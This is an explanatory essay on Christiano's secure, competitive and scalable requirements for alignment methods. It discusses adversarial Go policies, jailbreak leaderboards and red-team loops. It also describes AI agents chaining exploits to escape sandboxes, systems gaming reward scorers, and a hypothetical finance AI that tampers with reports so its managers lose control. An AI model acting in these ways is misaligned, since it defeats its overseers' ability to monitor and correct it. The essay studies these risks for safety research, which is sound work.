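# Secure, competitive and scalable: three requirements for AI alignment methods, and whether one method can meet them all

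## What the three requirements say

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post of 6 February 2017, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, that work on this problem should aim at methods with three properties. The methods should be secure, meaning that the system behaves acceptably even when an adversary influences its environment. They should be competitive, meaning that an aligned system costs only slightly more and performs only slightly worse than the best system anyone could build by any means. And they should be scalable, meaning that they keep working when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

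Christiano finished his doctorate in learning theory that same year. He then joined OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and he had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI alignment, reposted the piece in January 2019.

### Alignment and the training distribution

"Aligned" here describes only what a system is trying to do, not how good it is at doing it. Suppose an AI that manages a company's payments pays a supplier two weeks early because it thinks the finance director wants to keep suppliers happy, when she would rather have held on to the cash. The system is aligned but has made a mistake. If it instead pays early because that raises a score it has learned to increase, whatever the director wants, it is unaligned, and making it more capable will not help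 her.

Christiano concedes that this definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice they mostly study whether AI behaves as intended.

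Developers train such a system on examples rather than writing out the rules by which it decides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model consists of layers of simple connected units, and when it makes mistakes the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections so that it does better. Developers choose a numerical score, called the objective, to measure how well it does. For the payments system, the objective might be agreement with what the company's accountants decided on 200,000 past invoices. Developers might instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. In both cases, the training distribution is the range of inputs in the examples and how often each kind appears. Some kinds of invoice, for example, turn up every day and others once a year.

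Training reduces the average error over that distribution. This average is the sum of p(x) · L(x) over all inputs x, where p(x) is the frequency of x in training and L(x) is the error on x, on a scale from 0 to 1. An invoice of a sort that never occurs in training has p(x) = 0, so the system's behaviour on it doesn't affect the sum. An invoice that occurs once in a million adds at most one millionth, even if the system responds by emptying the company's account. A system can therefore have a low average error and still fail disastrously on some inputs. In practice, models often cope well with unfamiliar inputs, but the training objective does not ensure this. Christiano makes the strong claim that a trained model can behave arbitrarily badly away from the training distribution, and also on a small part of it.

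A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system sees in training and those it sees in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple constructed example. An agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains a bridge and fatal lava tiles. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In deployment, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is still fatal. An agent that has learned to steer by the guardrails can pass every test and then walk into the lava in deployment.

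*When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) provides a measured example, though from a small, exploratory benchmark. The researchers gave search agents a fixed set of written instructions distilled from one model's runs, then varied both the model and the size of its context window. In one of the changed conditions, the share of runs that repeated an identical search rose from 17.3% to 39.3%, and the share that submitted an answer within ten tool calls fell from 78% to 30%. When the context window changed, first-attempt accuracy held steady or rose slightly but success within three attempts fell, so tracking first-attempt accuracy alone would have missed these problems.

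According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), shift is especially hard to handle in agents because their actions can change the environment they work in. Suppliers who learn which invoices the payments system settles first will start to write theirs the same way, and an archive of past invoices can't show the result. Christiano made the same point in 2017 and added that AI systems all face the same world, so a change that makes one fail may make many fail together.

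### The post and its definitions

Christiano sorted the promising work into three directions. The first, reliability and robustness, means trying to build systems that behave acceptably in the worst case as well as on the training distribution. The second, oversight or reward learning, means constructing objectives and training strategies that lead a system to do what people intend. The third, deliberation and amplification, means looking for ways to exceed human performance without abandoning human preferences. His lists of approaches are short because he thought most research programmes were very unlikely to satisfy the three requirements.

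Two of the requirements, competitiveness and scalability, had appeared a month before the post in *Scalable AI control*, the slides of a talk by Christiano (2017). He started from a "benchmark AI" and asked for an aligned counterpart that would be nearly as efficient and would remain so as the ingredients of AI improved. (He later spoke of an unaligned benchmark, the most capable system that people could build with no regard to alignment.) Security was not among the goals in the talk, though "robust learning" was on his list of problems to solve. The post made security a separate requirement.

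Christiano calls a method secure if it works even in "the least convenient world", where nature itself behaves like an opponent. The adversary may be a forger who writes false invoices, another AI system that probes the payments system for weaknesses, or just the worst case that an analyst assumes on paper. No system does well on every input, and a good forgery may fool this one into paying a bill. But Christiano hopes that an AI system will never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the computing hardware and the training process. Showing that a method is secure takes argument and analysis as well as successful tests, because the adversary can pick an input that nobody has tried.

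The competitive requirement concerns how much developers give up to avoid building an unsafe AI system, which Christiano notes they could easily do by building a spreadsheet instead. Ideally, an aligned system needs no extra engineering for each domain and not much more data or computation, and its developers can use whatever techniques they like. Christiano's more exact test is that the extra cost should be sublinear. If developers spend R in total, and C(R) of that on alignment research and the running costs of alignment, then C(R)/R should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. A cost that grows as the square root of R would pass, since it could rise from 10 units out of 100 to 100 units out of 10,000, reducing its share from 10% to 1%, while a cost that stayed at 1% of R would fail. But in an earlier post on the site Arbital, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano wrote that a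 technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would seem great. The limit of zero is therefore best read as an ideal, and he would probably be happy with a method that came close.

A method is scalable if it keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, whether through more data, faster computers, richer models or better training algorithms. A team that has aligned this year's payments system has not yet shown that its method will work on next year's. Christiano calls the requirement extremely demanding and thinks it probably rules out any approach in which engineers write the reward function by hand.

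### Two out of three

A method can satisfy any two of the requirements and miss the third, as the payments system shows.

A method can be competitive and scalable without being secure. Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its invoices, and its accountants rate the system's decisions with help from its latest version, which flags what they might overlook. The checking then improves along with the system. Assume this keeps the system aligned on ordinary invoices at every level of capability, which makes the method scalable. The method is also competitive, because the ratings cost little and the system pays bills as fast as any rival's. But nobody has looked for the inputs on which it fails. One day a fraudster sends a document unlike anything the accountants have rated, and from then on the system moves the company's money where the fraudster wants it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute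 lists "hijacking" by fraudsters among the known problems of AI agents, and considers the agents' safety and security a key bottleneck to adoption.

The company could close that gap by restricting the AI's payments. A small separate program, which the AI cannot alter, would let money go only to payees on a list, in amounts that staff have confirmed by telephone. However strange the document, and however capable the AI becomes, the worst it could do is pay a confirmed bill at a bad moment. So the method is secure and scalable, as long as the program works as intended and the AI cannot influence the staff. But it is far from competitive. Staff would do much of the work the company bought the AI to do, bills would wait in a queue, and a rival that lets its AI pay freely would collect the discounts for prompt payment. Slightly tighter restrictions would leave the company with the equivalent of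 Christiano's spreadsheet.

Now suppose that engineers write a scoring rule by hand: pay on time, keep fees low, never pay without a matching order. This year's system is simple enough for them to analyse everything it can do and show that no input, not even a forged document, leads it to disaster. The rule costs almost nothing, so the method is secure and competitive. Then the company puts a much more capable learner under the same rule, and the new system discovers that it can place orders itself to match whatever payments raise its score. The rule only approximated what the company wanted, but the old system was too weak for the difference to matter. Christiano makes the general point that an agent with an imperfect reward function is likely to fail once it becomes sophisticated enough, unless the reward function becomes more sophisticated in parallel. The engineers could redo their analysis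 for every new model, but then the method may no longer be competitive.

### Why the standards are strict

Christiano offers the three requirements as standards for research. He objects to "works well enough" as an approach to alignment research, but leaves open whether it is a good way to build AI. He also leaves open whether any method can meet all three requirements. He invites disagreement, and would rather people argue against the strong forms of the requirements than quietly settle for milder ones.

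Each requirement has its own reasons, to do with attackers, rivals and the pace of progress, but all three also share one. The future of AI is so hard to foresee, he argues, that it is easy to be too optimistic in judging that a method with a known weakness will probably be OK. A strict standard leaves less room for this mistake. If developers using a method cannot use some technique, the method is clearly not competitive in general, but judging how uncompetitive it is would require knowing how much the technique will matter in ten years. Similarly, the hand-written scoring rule plainly breaks at some level of capability, but nobody can say with confidence which level.

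This argument is about how researchers go wrong, and it does not imply that weaker methods will fail. In the earlier post on Arbital, Christiano even guessed that doing nothing about control would turn out to be enough for the progress that actually occurs. He compared himself to someone who designs safety features at a car company. Even if the finished car will surely have all reasonable precautions, the designer still has to work out what they should be by imagining the car without them. So one can share his optimism about the outcome and still accept the standard.

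The premise that such forecasts lean towards optimism is harder to assess, and Christiano gives no data for it. Some later evidence bears on it indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compared forecasts of a small language model's failures under two conditions. The forecast error was 3.08 when the prompts used to fit the forecast came from the same distribution as those in deployment, and 13.83 when they came from different families of prompts, although other differences between the two set-ups make the comparison less clear. The first finding is about usefulness, and the second shows that forecasts got worse but not that they were too optimistic. Neither covers predictions about alignment methods, so for those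 the premise rests on judgement, though it seems reasonable.

A standard strict enough to catch every mistaken "probably OK" will also reject some methods that would have been OK. One reader complained under the repost that the requirements do not seem strictly necessary for good outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately uses a weaker definition of success in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* His definition does not require methods to be safe at all scales or to keep pace with extremely incautious competitors. It also allows people to give up some of the benefits of AI for safety, as the company does when it keeps its list of confirmed payees.

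## How an adversary changes what counts as a solution

Of the three requirements, security departs furthest from ordinary machine learning. Training reduces a system's average error, but security depends on its worst-case error. An adversary can be anything that selects inputs or conditions to make the system fail, and it needs only one input that works, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

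### The average input and the worst one

As before, p(x) is the frequency of an input x in training. Write θ for the system's parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts, and L(θ, x) for the error that a system with parameters θ makes on x. Ordinary training searches for the θ that minimises the average error:

Σ p(x) · L(θ, x), summed over all inputs x.

The worst-case objective needs one more symbol, X, for the set of inputs that could reach the system at all. It asks for the θ that minimises the largest error anywhere in that set:

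max L(θ, x), taken over all x in X.

The second expression doesn't include the frequencies of inputs, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. Suppose one payments system makes an error of 0.01 on every invoice, while another makes an error of 1 on one invoice in a million and no error on the rest. Their average errors are 0.01 and 0.000001, so training would strongly favor the second system. The first system is better under the worst-case objective because its largest error is 0.01, compared with 1 for the second.

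Now suppose the one-in-a-million invoice makes the system empty the company's account. This behaviour is catastrophic, meaning that even a single instance is unacceptable. Before release, the developers test the system on a million invoices drawn at random from the usual supply. Each test misses the fault with probability 0.999999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the system then handles 100,000 invoices a day, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, which is a little under 10% a day and about 95% over a month.

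More testing helps, but slowly. To keep the chance of a disaster below 1% over a year of such use, the fault would have to occur on fewer than one in 3.6 billion invoices. To be 95% confident of that, the developers would need to run about 11 billion random tests without a failure.

All this assumes that invoices arrive by chance, but a fraudster can choose which ones to send. Suppose the fault depends on 20 yes-or-no features of an invoice, and only one of the 2^20 combinations (about a million) triggers it. A fraudster who guesses blindly, without repeating himself, will need about half a million tries on average. If the system's responses show whether each change brings him closer, he can work out the features one at a time and needs only about 20 tries. After that, he can send the same invoice whenever he likes. The one-in-a-million rate applies to the usual supply of invoices, so it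 doesn't measure the company's risk when a fraudster chooses them.

People who attack neural networks can often use the slope of the error as a guide. Nicholas Carlini, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, explains that training follows this slope downwards by adjusting the parameters, while an attack follows it upwards by adjusting the input. He also recommends thinking about adversaries to people who don't expect any, because an adversary gives a good estimate of the true worst case, and a failure that someone can't cause on purpose won't happen by chance.

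The estimate depends on the attacker's skill, though, because a successful attack proves only that the largest error is at least as high as the one it found. If an attack fails, a stronger one might still find a higher error. Researchers in Carlini's field, who try to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling a classifier, wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress. One defence published at a leading security conference seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 100%, but accuracy fell to 5% when Carlini changed one character in the attack code.

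Christiano has proposed making the adversary part of development. As *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* describes the proposal, a "red team" gets access to a trained system in simulation and tries to construct a believable situation in which the system would fail disastrously. If the team succeeds, the developers add the case to the training data and the team starts again, until it can find no more failures. Reaching that point would be much better evidence than a million random invoices. But the result would partly reflect the team's skill, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that red teams do not catch all the flaws that users find after release.

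An argument can cover inputs that nobody has tried, because it relies on something all the inputs have in common. For example, the company can pay only those on its list of confirmed payees, so no invoice, however cleverly forged, can send money to anyone else. Formally verified software has the same advantage, because a proof that covers every input holds however intelligent the attacker is. Researchers have only recently begun to adapt such proofs to neural networks, so the company has little besides tests for the inside of the payments system.

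### What security does not ask for

Christiano requires the system to avoid catastrophe on every input, which is weaker than the worst-case objective's literal demand for good performance on every forgery. To express his requirement, we can add a second score, C(θ, x), which is 1 if the system behaves catastrophically on x and 0 otherwise. The developers still try to make the average of L(θ, x) small, while keeping C(θ, x) at 0 for every x in X. Paying a forged bill adds to the average of L, while emptying the account makes C equal to 1.

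FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies attacks on AI systems, set a similarly low bar in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick them into giving away 10% more in a trade. FAR.AI still gave only a 20% subjective probability that this would happen before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen later, and 35% that it would never happen.

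The lower standard is easier to meet, but it is harder to measure whether a defence meets it. L is simple for a picture of a cat because everyone agrees on the right label. Carlini points out that nobody knows how to write down a function that equals 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. He thinks text may well be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer possibilities. But he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts that anyone can do this for a language model.

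Christiano assumes that operators control the hardware and the training, so the requirement does not cover a thief who copies the system's parameters and retrains them, or an engineer who takes a bribe to change the objective. The company has to stop them with ordinary computer security. However, the boundary between this requirement and computer security is not sharp. In another essay, *Security and Alignment*, Christiano argued that an AI system's code, hardware and rewards should all be stable in the face of adversaries, and that adversaries will probably deliberately cause any hard failure before it arises naturally.

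### Four adversaries

How large X is, and how well something searches it, depends on what is doing the selecting.

An analyst can treat nature as hostile without believing that a real attacker exists. For the payments system, the worst case might be a new tax form that arrives during a currency reform, on a day when half the staff are away. Nobody planned this or gains from it. Because this adversary is hypothetical, it has unlimited resources and never overlooks anything, which makes it the most demanding kind.

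Human attackers are more limited because they have to pay for their attempts, they get tired, and some of them get caught. But they learn from what nearly worked, share what did work, and can switch to whichever system is easiest to fool.

An attack by another AI system may look the same to its target as an attack by a person, but it does not need a skilled person behind every attempt. Whoever runs the attacking system can make a thousand copies of it and leave them running overnight.

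A system can also find loopholes in its own training signal. Suppose a learned scorer rates the plans that the payments system considers, and overrates one bad plan in a million so badly that it beats every honest one. Someone picking a plan at random would almost never choose such a plan, but a search for the highest score among a million random plans has a 63% chance of encountering one, and will choose it if it does. According to FAR.AI's 2023 essay, exploiting the scorer is in effect part of the training objective whenever the scorer supplies the reward, and the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the system being intelligent or malicious.

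*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* gives three reasons for requiring security, and they assume different adversaries. One reason, which also supports the other requirements, is that people are too easily optimistic about an unclear future. This reason assumes only hostile nature, so it would hold even in a world without criminals.

The second reason is the speed of AI progress. People are used to fixing technology after it goes wrong, which works when progress is slow compared with human judgement and planning. Christiano thinks powerful AI will quite likely arrive during or after a period of acceleration, when there may be too little time to fix one failure before a larger one follows. This problem can also arise without an attacker, but it is more worrying if systems are searching for loopholes themselves, because more capable systems are better at finding them.

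The remaining reason is that the world contains adversaries. Human attackers would be enough to show this, but Christiano says he isn't particularly worried about them. He worries most about a future in which AI systems can do the skilled work of an attack, so that launching one takes only money, which attackers can earn by launching attacks. He adds that if machine learning is insecure and almost all software uses it, it will be hard to write any secure software.

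Christiano discusses systems that search for loopholes in their training signal separately from the three reasons. He does so under reward learning, where he notes that a sophisticated agent can game a simple objective. Such systems have since become the most disputed of the four adversaries.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak ones

Security would take no separate effort if high average skill also ensured worst-case reliability. The board game Go is a favourable test of this idea because the best programs play far better than any human, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

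Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, with access to its response to any position but not to its parameters. Using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid.

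Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. But an adversary that keeps winning sets a lower bound on it, just as a successful attack sets a lower bound on the worst-case error.

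Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was one KataGo's developer had already started using, which was to add hand-made examples of the fatal positions to the program's training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the adversary, much like Christiano's red-team loop with a program in place of the people. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The table shows how often an adversary won in each case. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

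| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | New, exploiting a different blunder | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
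| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they were built for but didn't generalise to new ones. The KataGo trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original adversary, and the one trained over nine rounds was beating all the earlier adversaries by the end. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so similar that a human player would find them about equally easy to handle, but the program had to learn to handle each one separately. The newly trained adversary reached its 81% with less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it was attacking.

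The 4% shows that the defences helped, at least when the program had time to search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all of them. These studies are strong evidence that good average performance does not produce good worst-case performance. But losing a game of Go is an ordinary error, and a program that can't avoid such errors might still avoid catastrophic behaviour, which is all Christiano asks for.

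### Safeguards on language models

The safeguards on language models come closer to his question, because developers design them to stop the most dangerous outputs rather than every mistake. They include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past them.

For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four companies' leading models in the summer of 2026. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by an experienced tester, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the tester's were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1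 Pro, 18 and 231 were. None were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team used the random search to estimate the average cost of finding one universal attack with its tools. The estimate was about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,200 for the other two, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

Capability alone doesn't explain this gap. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology vulnerabilities that the tester had found in its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in each of the other areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A separate security table by the security company F5, in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), gives the ranking some support, with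 Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

A score of zero could still leave many working attacks. The 1,000 random attacks came from more than 100 million possible combinations. By the same arithmetic as for the invoices, 1,000 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million. The 500 expert attempts make such a large number less likely, but they don't rule out working attacks. Because of the expense, Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to their target, the kind that beat the defended Go programs. They say that passing their test does not guarantee a secure model.

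Claude Fable 5, the model that did best in FAR.AI's July test, had needed a repair a few weeks earlier. Anthropic released it on 9 June and suspended access for everyone after a US government directive of 12 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had apparently found a jailbreak that let the model search for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, developed a system to detect and block such attempts, and restored access on 1 July, about two weeks before the test. A narrow jailbreak might not have counted as universal.

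These results are still better than the record in image classification would suggest. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on both Go studies, had long been pessimistic about defences against misuse, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces him as having recently become less so. Developers' evidence so far, though, comes mostly from tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. The company had earlier conceded about GPT-5.6, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*, that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

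### Attacks that need only money

Christiano's 2017 worry about attacks that require only money was a forecast. Since then, AI systems have begun to break out of their test environments. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, one leading developer disclosed that an experimental model had chained exploits to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. An August 2026 review by F5 covers three agents that left their sandboxes during evaluation.

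These incidents support the forecast's claim about skill. Chaining exploits is skilled work, and Gleave says in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* that AI agents can now hack into corporate networks. This fits the longer trend in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and started to complete expert-level ones in 2025.

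Money alone may not be enough now, because an outsider can't necessarily buy access to an experimental model or an agent still under evaluation. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An attacker therefore needs access as well as money to use the strongest systems. FAR.AI's figures suggest that access to weaker ones is cheap, since finding a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in the cyber area cost about $24. But that jailbreak only gets answers in a chat, and FAR.AI did not test whether the jailbroken model could carry out an attack as an agent.

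According to the forecast, attacks could also fund further attacks. The escapes don't support this, since leaving a sandbox earns nothing by itself, but they do suggest that the four adversaries can overlap. If a system broke out to get a higher score, it would be exploiting a loophole in its training signal, but the owner of the next computer it reached would see an attack by somebody else's AI.

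Agents that can escape a sandbox also somewhat weaken the assumption that operators control the hardware, because operators keep that control partly through sandboxes.

### Do you need security if you can avoid the adversary?

Almost everyone accepts that human attackers exist. Alignment researchers disagree mainly about whether the AI system itself should count as an adversary, and that disagreement began long before these escapes.

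*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) responds to researcher Rohin Shah's view that people make useful things that do what they want by understanding how they work and putting them together deliberately. On that view, understanding AI better makes it both more useful and safer. Pace argues that this approach stops being enough when something much more powerful is looking for flaws, and that AI research is unusual because its goal is to create powerful optimisers. Unlike a bridge with a slight design error, a flawed optimiser could search for its own weak points and hide them until it can exploit them all at once.

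Pace is especially critical of fixing problems as they appear. If guards let prisoners work unsupervised in a set of offices and then start watching office 17, the prisoners will do better work in office 17 and dig their tunnel from office 18. In the same way, he argues, a partial improvement in our ability to see what an AI system is doing can make the system more useful without making it more secure. The later Go studies fit this argument rather well. Each defence blocked the attack that the researchers had found, but the next adversary won with a variation of it.

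Shah replied in the comments that security against a powerful adversary is unnecessary if nobody builds one. He listed several ways this could happen. People might coordinate not to build such systems, or powerful systems might not have explicit goals. Human abilities might grow along with the AI's. Researchers might align systems slightly smarter than humans and use them to help design the next ones. He also conceded that a series of patches might be enough, though he didn't much like that argument.

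Shah still saw some value in security thinking. A plan that relies on detecting adversarial behaviour before it takes hold needs a very reliable detector, because a random failure could let an adversary develop. But nothing is working against the detector at that stage, so a very low failure rate is enough. In terms of the two objectives, p(x) matters again, because the inputs arise by chance. A large number of tests therefore gives useful information about the risk, though the number needed may be enormous, as the 11 billion invoices show. Shah's position also depends on capabilities growing gradually. He wrote that he would expect his beliefs to change radically if he became convinced that capabilities would jump.

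Another commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* explained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent advocate of security thinking, holds a "non-adversarial principle": it is silly to build a powerful system that works against you, so you shouldn't do it in any context. He recommends a security mindset mainly to avoid building such a system, and only secondarily as protection if one appears. The commenter added that, for MIRI, the danger comes from optimisation that finds loopholes and produces strange, extreme results, and that hostility would be a likely consequence of getting this wrong.

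Shah agreed that everyone was aiming for a world without powerful adversaries. They still disagreed about how hard this is and what a method may assume. Yudkowsky wants methods that would still work if a system turned out far more powerful than its designers intended. Shah agreed that this would be better, all else equal, but expected it to take a lot more time and effort, which researchers may not have. He also hoped that smaller failures would come first and show people what to look for. The sandbox escapes are arguably such failures, worrying but not catastrophic, though it is not yet clear how much developers will learn from them.

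Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to the security analogy. He argues that the mathematical laws governing training are not adversaries, because they don't reason about how to defeat you as an opponent in computer security does. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thinks the real research question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specification, and he sees enormous progress on that question, mostly from large pretrained models. He cites a study of the language model RoBERTa, in which more pretraining moved the model away from shortcuts that merely fitted a small set of examples and towards proper linguistic rules.

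One reader accepted that training is neutral but argued that developers still need a security mindset when they choose the objective and the training examples. Training searches a space of possible programs for one that scores well on that objective and those examples. Although the search isn't trying to trick anyone, the program it finds may be, and by then the developers have already made their choices. This reader thought that most objectives would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, while Pope's optimism suggests a much wider target.

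The reader's reply seems right but incomplete. A search can pick out the one overrated plan in a million without thinking, so Pope's observation gives no protection against loopholes. It does show that analysts choose to treat nature as hostile when they reason about the worst case in training, and that this may be too pessimistic about how models generalise in practice. Pope's objection also doesn't address human attackers or other AI systems.

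The security company Gray Swan tested how often current models exploit loopholes in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pope could cite the lowest rate as a sign that developers can train most of this behaviour away, while his critics could cite the highest, which also comes from a large pretrained model. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 800 cases a day in a system used 100,000 times a day, although ordinary work probably contains fewer loopholes than these scenarios, and most cases would be ordinary cheating rather than catastrophes.

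## Why an alignment method must keep up with unaligned systems

Defending a system against forgers, hostile AI and its own loopholes takes time and money, and a developer who skips this work can build a similar system for less. Christiano's competitive requirement is about the size of this disadvantage, which many researchers call the alignment tax. He measures it against the best unaligned system, which he calls the unaligned benchmark. He thinks that the further aligned systems fall short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone will feel to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

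### A system to compete with

Christiano likes to have a particular algorithm in mind so he can work out how it would cause trouble and look for a safer variant. In March 2018 he described one such algorithm as a benchmark, with three parts that developers train side by side.

A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe next, given what it has done so far. A reward function learns to predict the scores people give to a sequence of actions and the observations likely to follow. The remaining part chooses actions roughly as the program AlphaZero chooses moves in board games. It searches through many possible sequences, using the generative model to predict the results and the reward function to score them. A network then learns to suggest the actions that the search ranked highest, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

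Suppose the company from the earlier sections used this design to run its whole finance department. The generative model would predict next month's reports, managers would score them, and the search would look for the actions that led to the best-scoring reports. Christiano finds it plausible that such a system could decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

He is also fairly sure it would be unsafe. The managers can only score what appears on their screens. The system can make the reports look good by running the finances well or by controlling what goes into the reports. The second is often easier because a report can show any figure, whatever is actually in the bank account. Managers who understood every action might notice the tampering, but a capable system's plans would be too complicated for them to follow, and could involve an outside accomplice who quietly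 alters the records. Asking the managers to score whether they are still in control doesn't solve this, because the system could take control while making it look as if they still had it.

A better reward function would still leave a second problem. Training favours networks that score well on the examples, and a network with the wrong goals can also score well. As the system improves, it may adopt the managers' goals, or it may learn that appearing helpful serves some other goal it has picked up. Christiano expects a mixture of both. A system that helps only because helping serves another goal will stop when that is no longer true, and if many companies use similar systems, those systems may all stop together.

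A safe variant would have to do the same jobs nearly as well without doing anything terrible. This rules out some obvious repairs, such as restricting the search to plans that a manager can follow, because the company would lose the plans that made the system worth buying. Christiano hopes to keep the powerful search and networks but change the training around them. AI assistants would help people judge plans that they couldn't judge alone, and further techniques would eliminate the remaining bad behaviour, without adding much overhead.

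The unaligned systems that an aligned one must compete with also improve. If somebody finds a better algorithm next year, a safe version of today's algorithm will no longer be competitive. Christiano therefore wants alignment techniques that work with an extremely wide range of learning methods. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he adds that a technique is more likely to work in unforeseen situations if it works in every situation researchers can foresee.

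### A falling share of the budget

Christiano's test is whether alignment's share of the total budget falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. This share is C(R)/R, where R is the total budget and C(R) is the part spent on alignment. Suppose C(R) = R^0.8. With a budget of 100,000 units, alignment takes 10,000 units, or 10%. With a budget of 10 billion, it takes 100 million, or 1%. The amount spent on alignment is 10,000 times larger, but a developer who skips it saves only 1% of the budget instead of 10%.

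Human review of every output fails this test. Suppose an output costs $4 to produce and $1 for a person to check. Review then takes 20% of the budget, however many outputs are produced. If cheaper computing cuts the production cost to $1, review's share rises to 50%, and at 10 cents it reaches 91%. The share will rise further if more capable systems produce outputs that are longer or harder to check, as seems likely.

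The company could check only a sample, and let the sample grow more slowly than the output. If it reviews 10,000 outputs out of 100,000 and 100 million out of 10 billion, the share it reviews falls from 10% to 1%, as Christiano wants. But if one output in a million has a certain fault, then at the larger scale an average of 99 faulty outputs will get past reviewers before they see the first. That may be acceptable if the fault makes a payment late, but if it empties the account, the company needs some other protection, whose cost also belongs in C(R).

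One weakness of the test is that it concerns only the limit. A method with C(R) = R^0.99 passes, although it would still take 79% of a budget of 10 billion. A falling fraction is therefore a good sign about the trend, but developers also need to know how large the fraction is at their current scale.

### Two ways to fall behind

A single fraction also doesn't show where the loss occurs. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and divided it into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the things people want advanced AI for.

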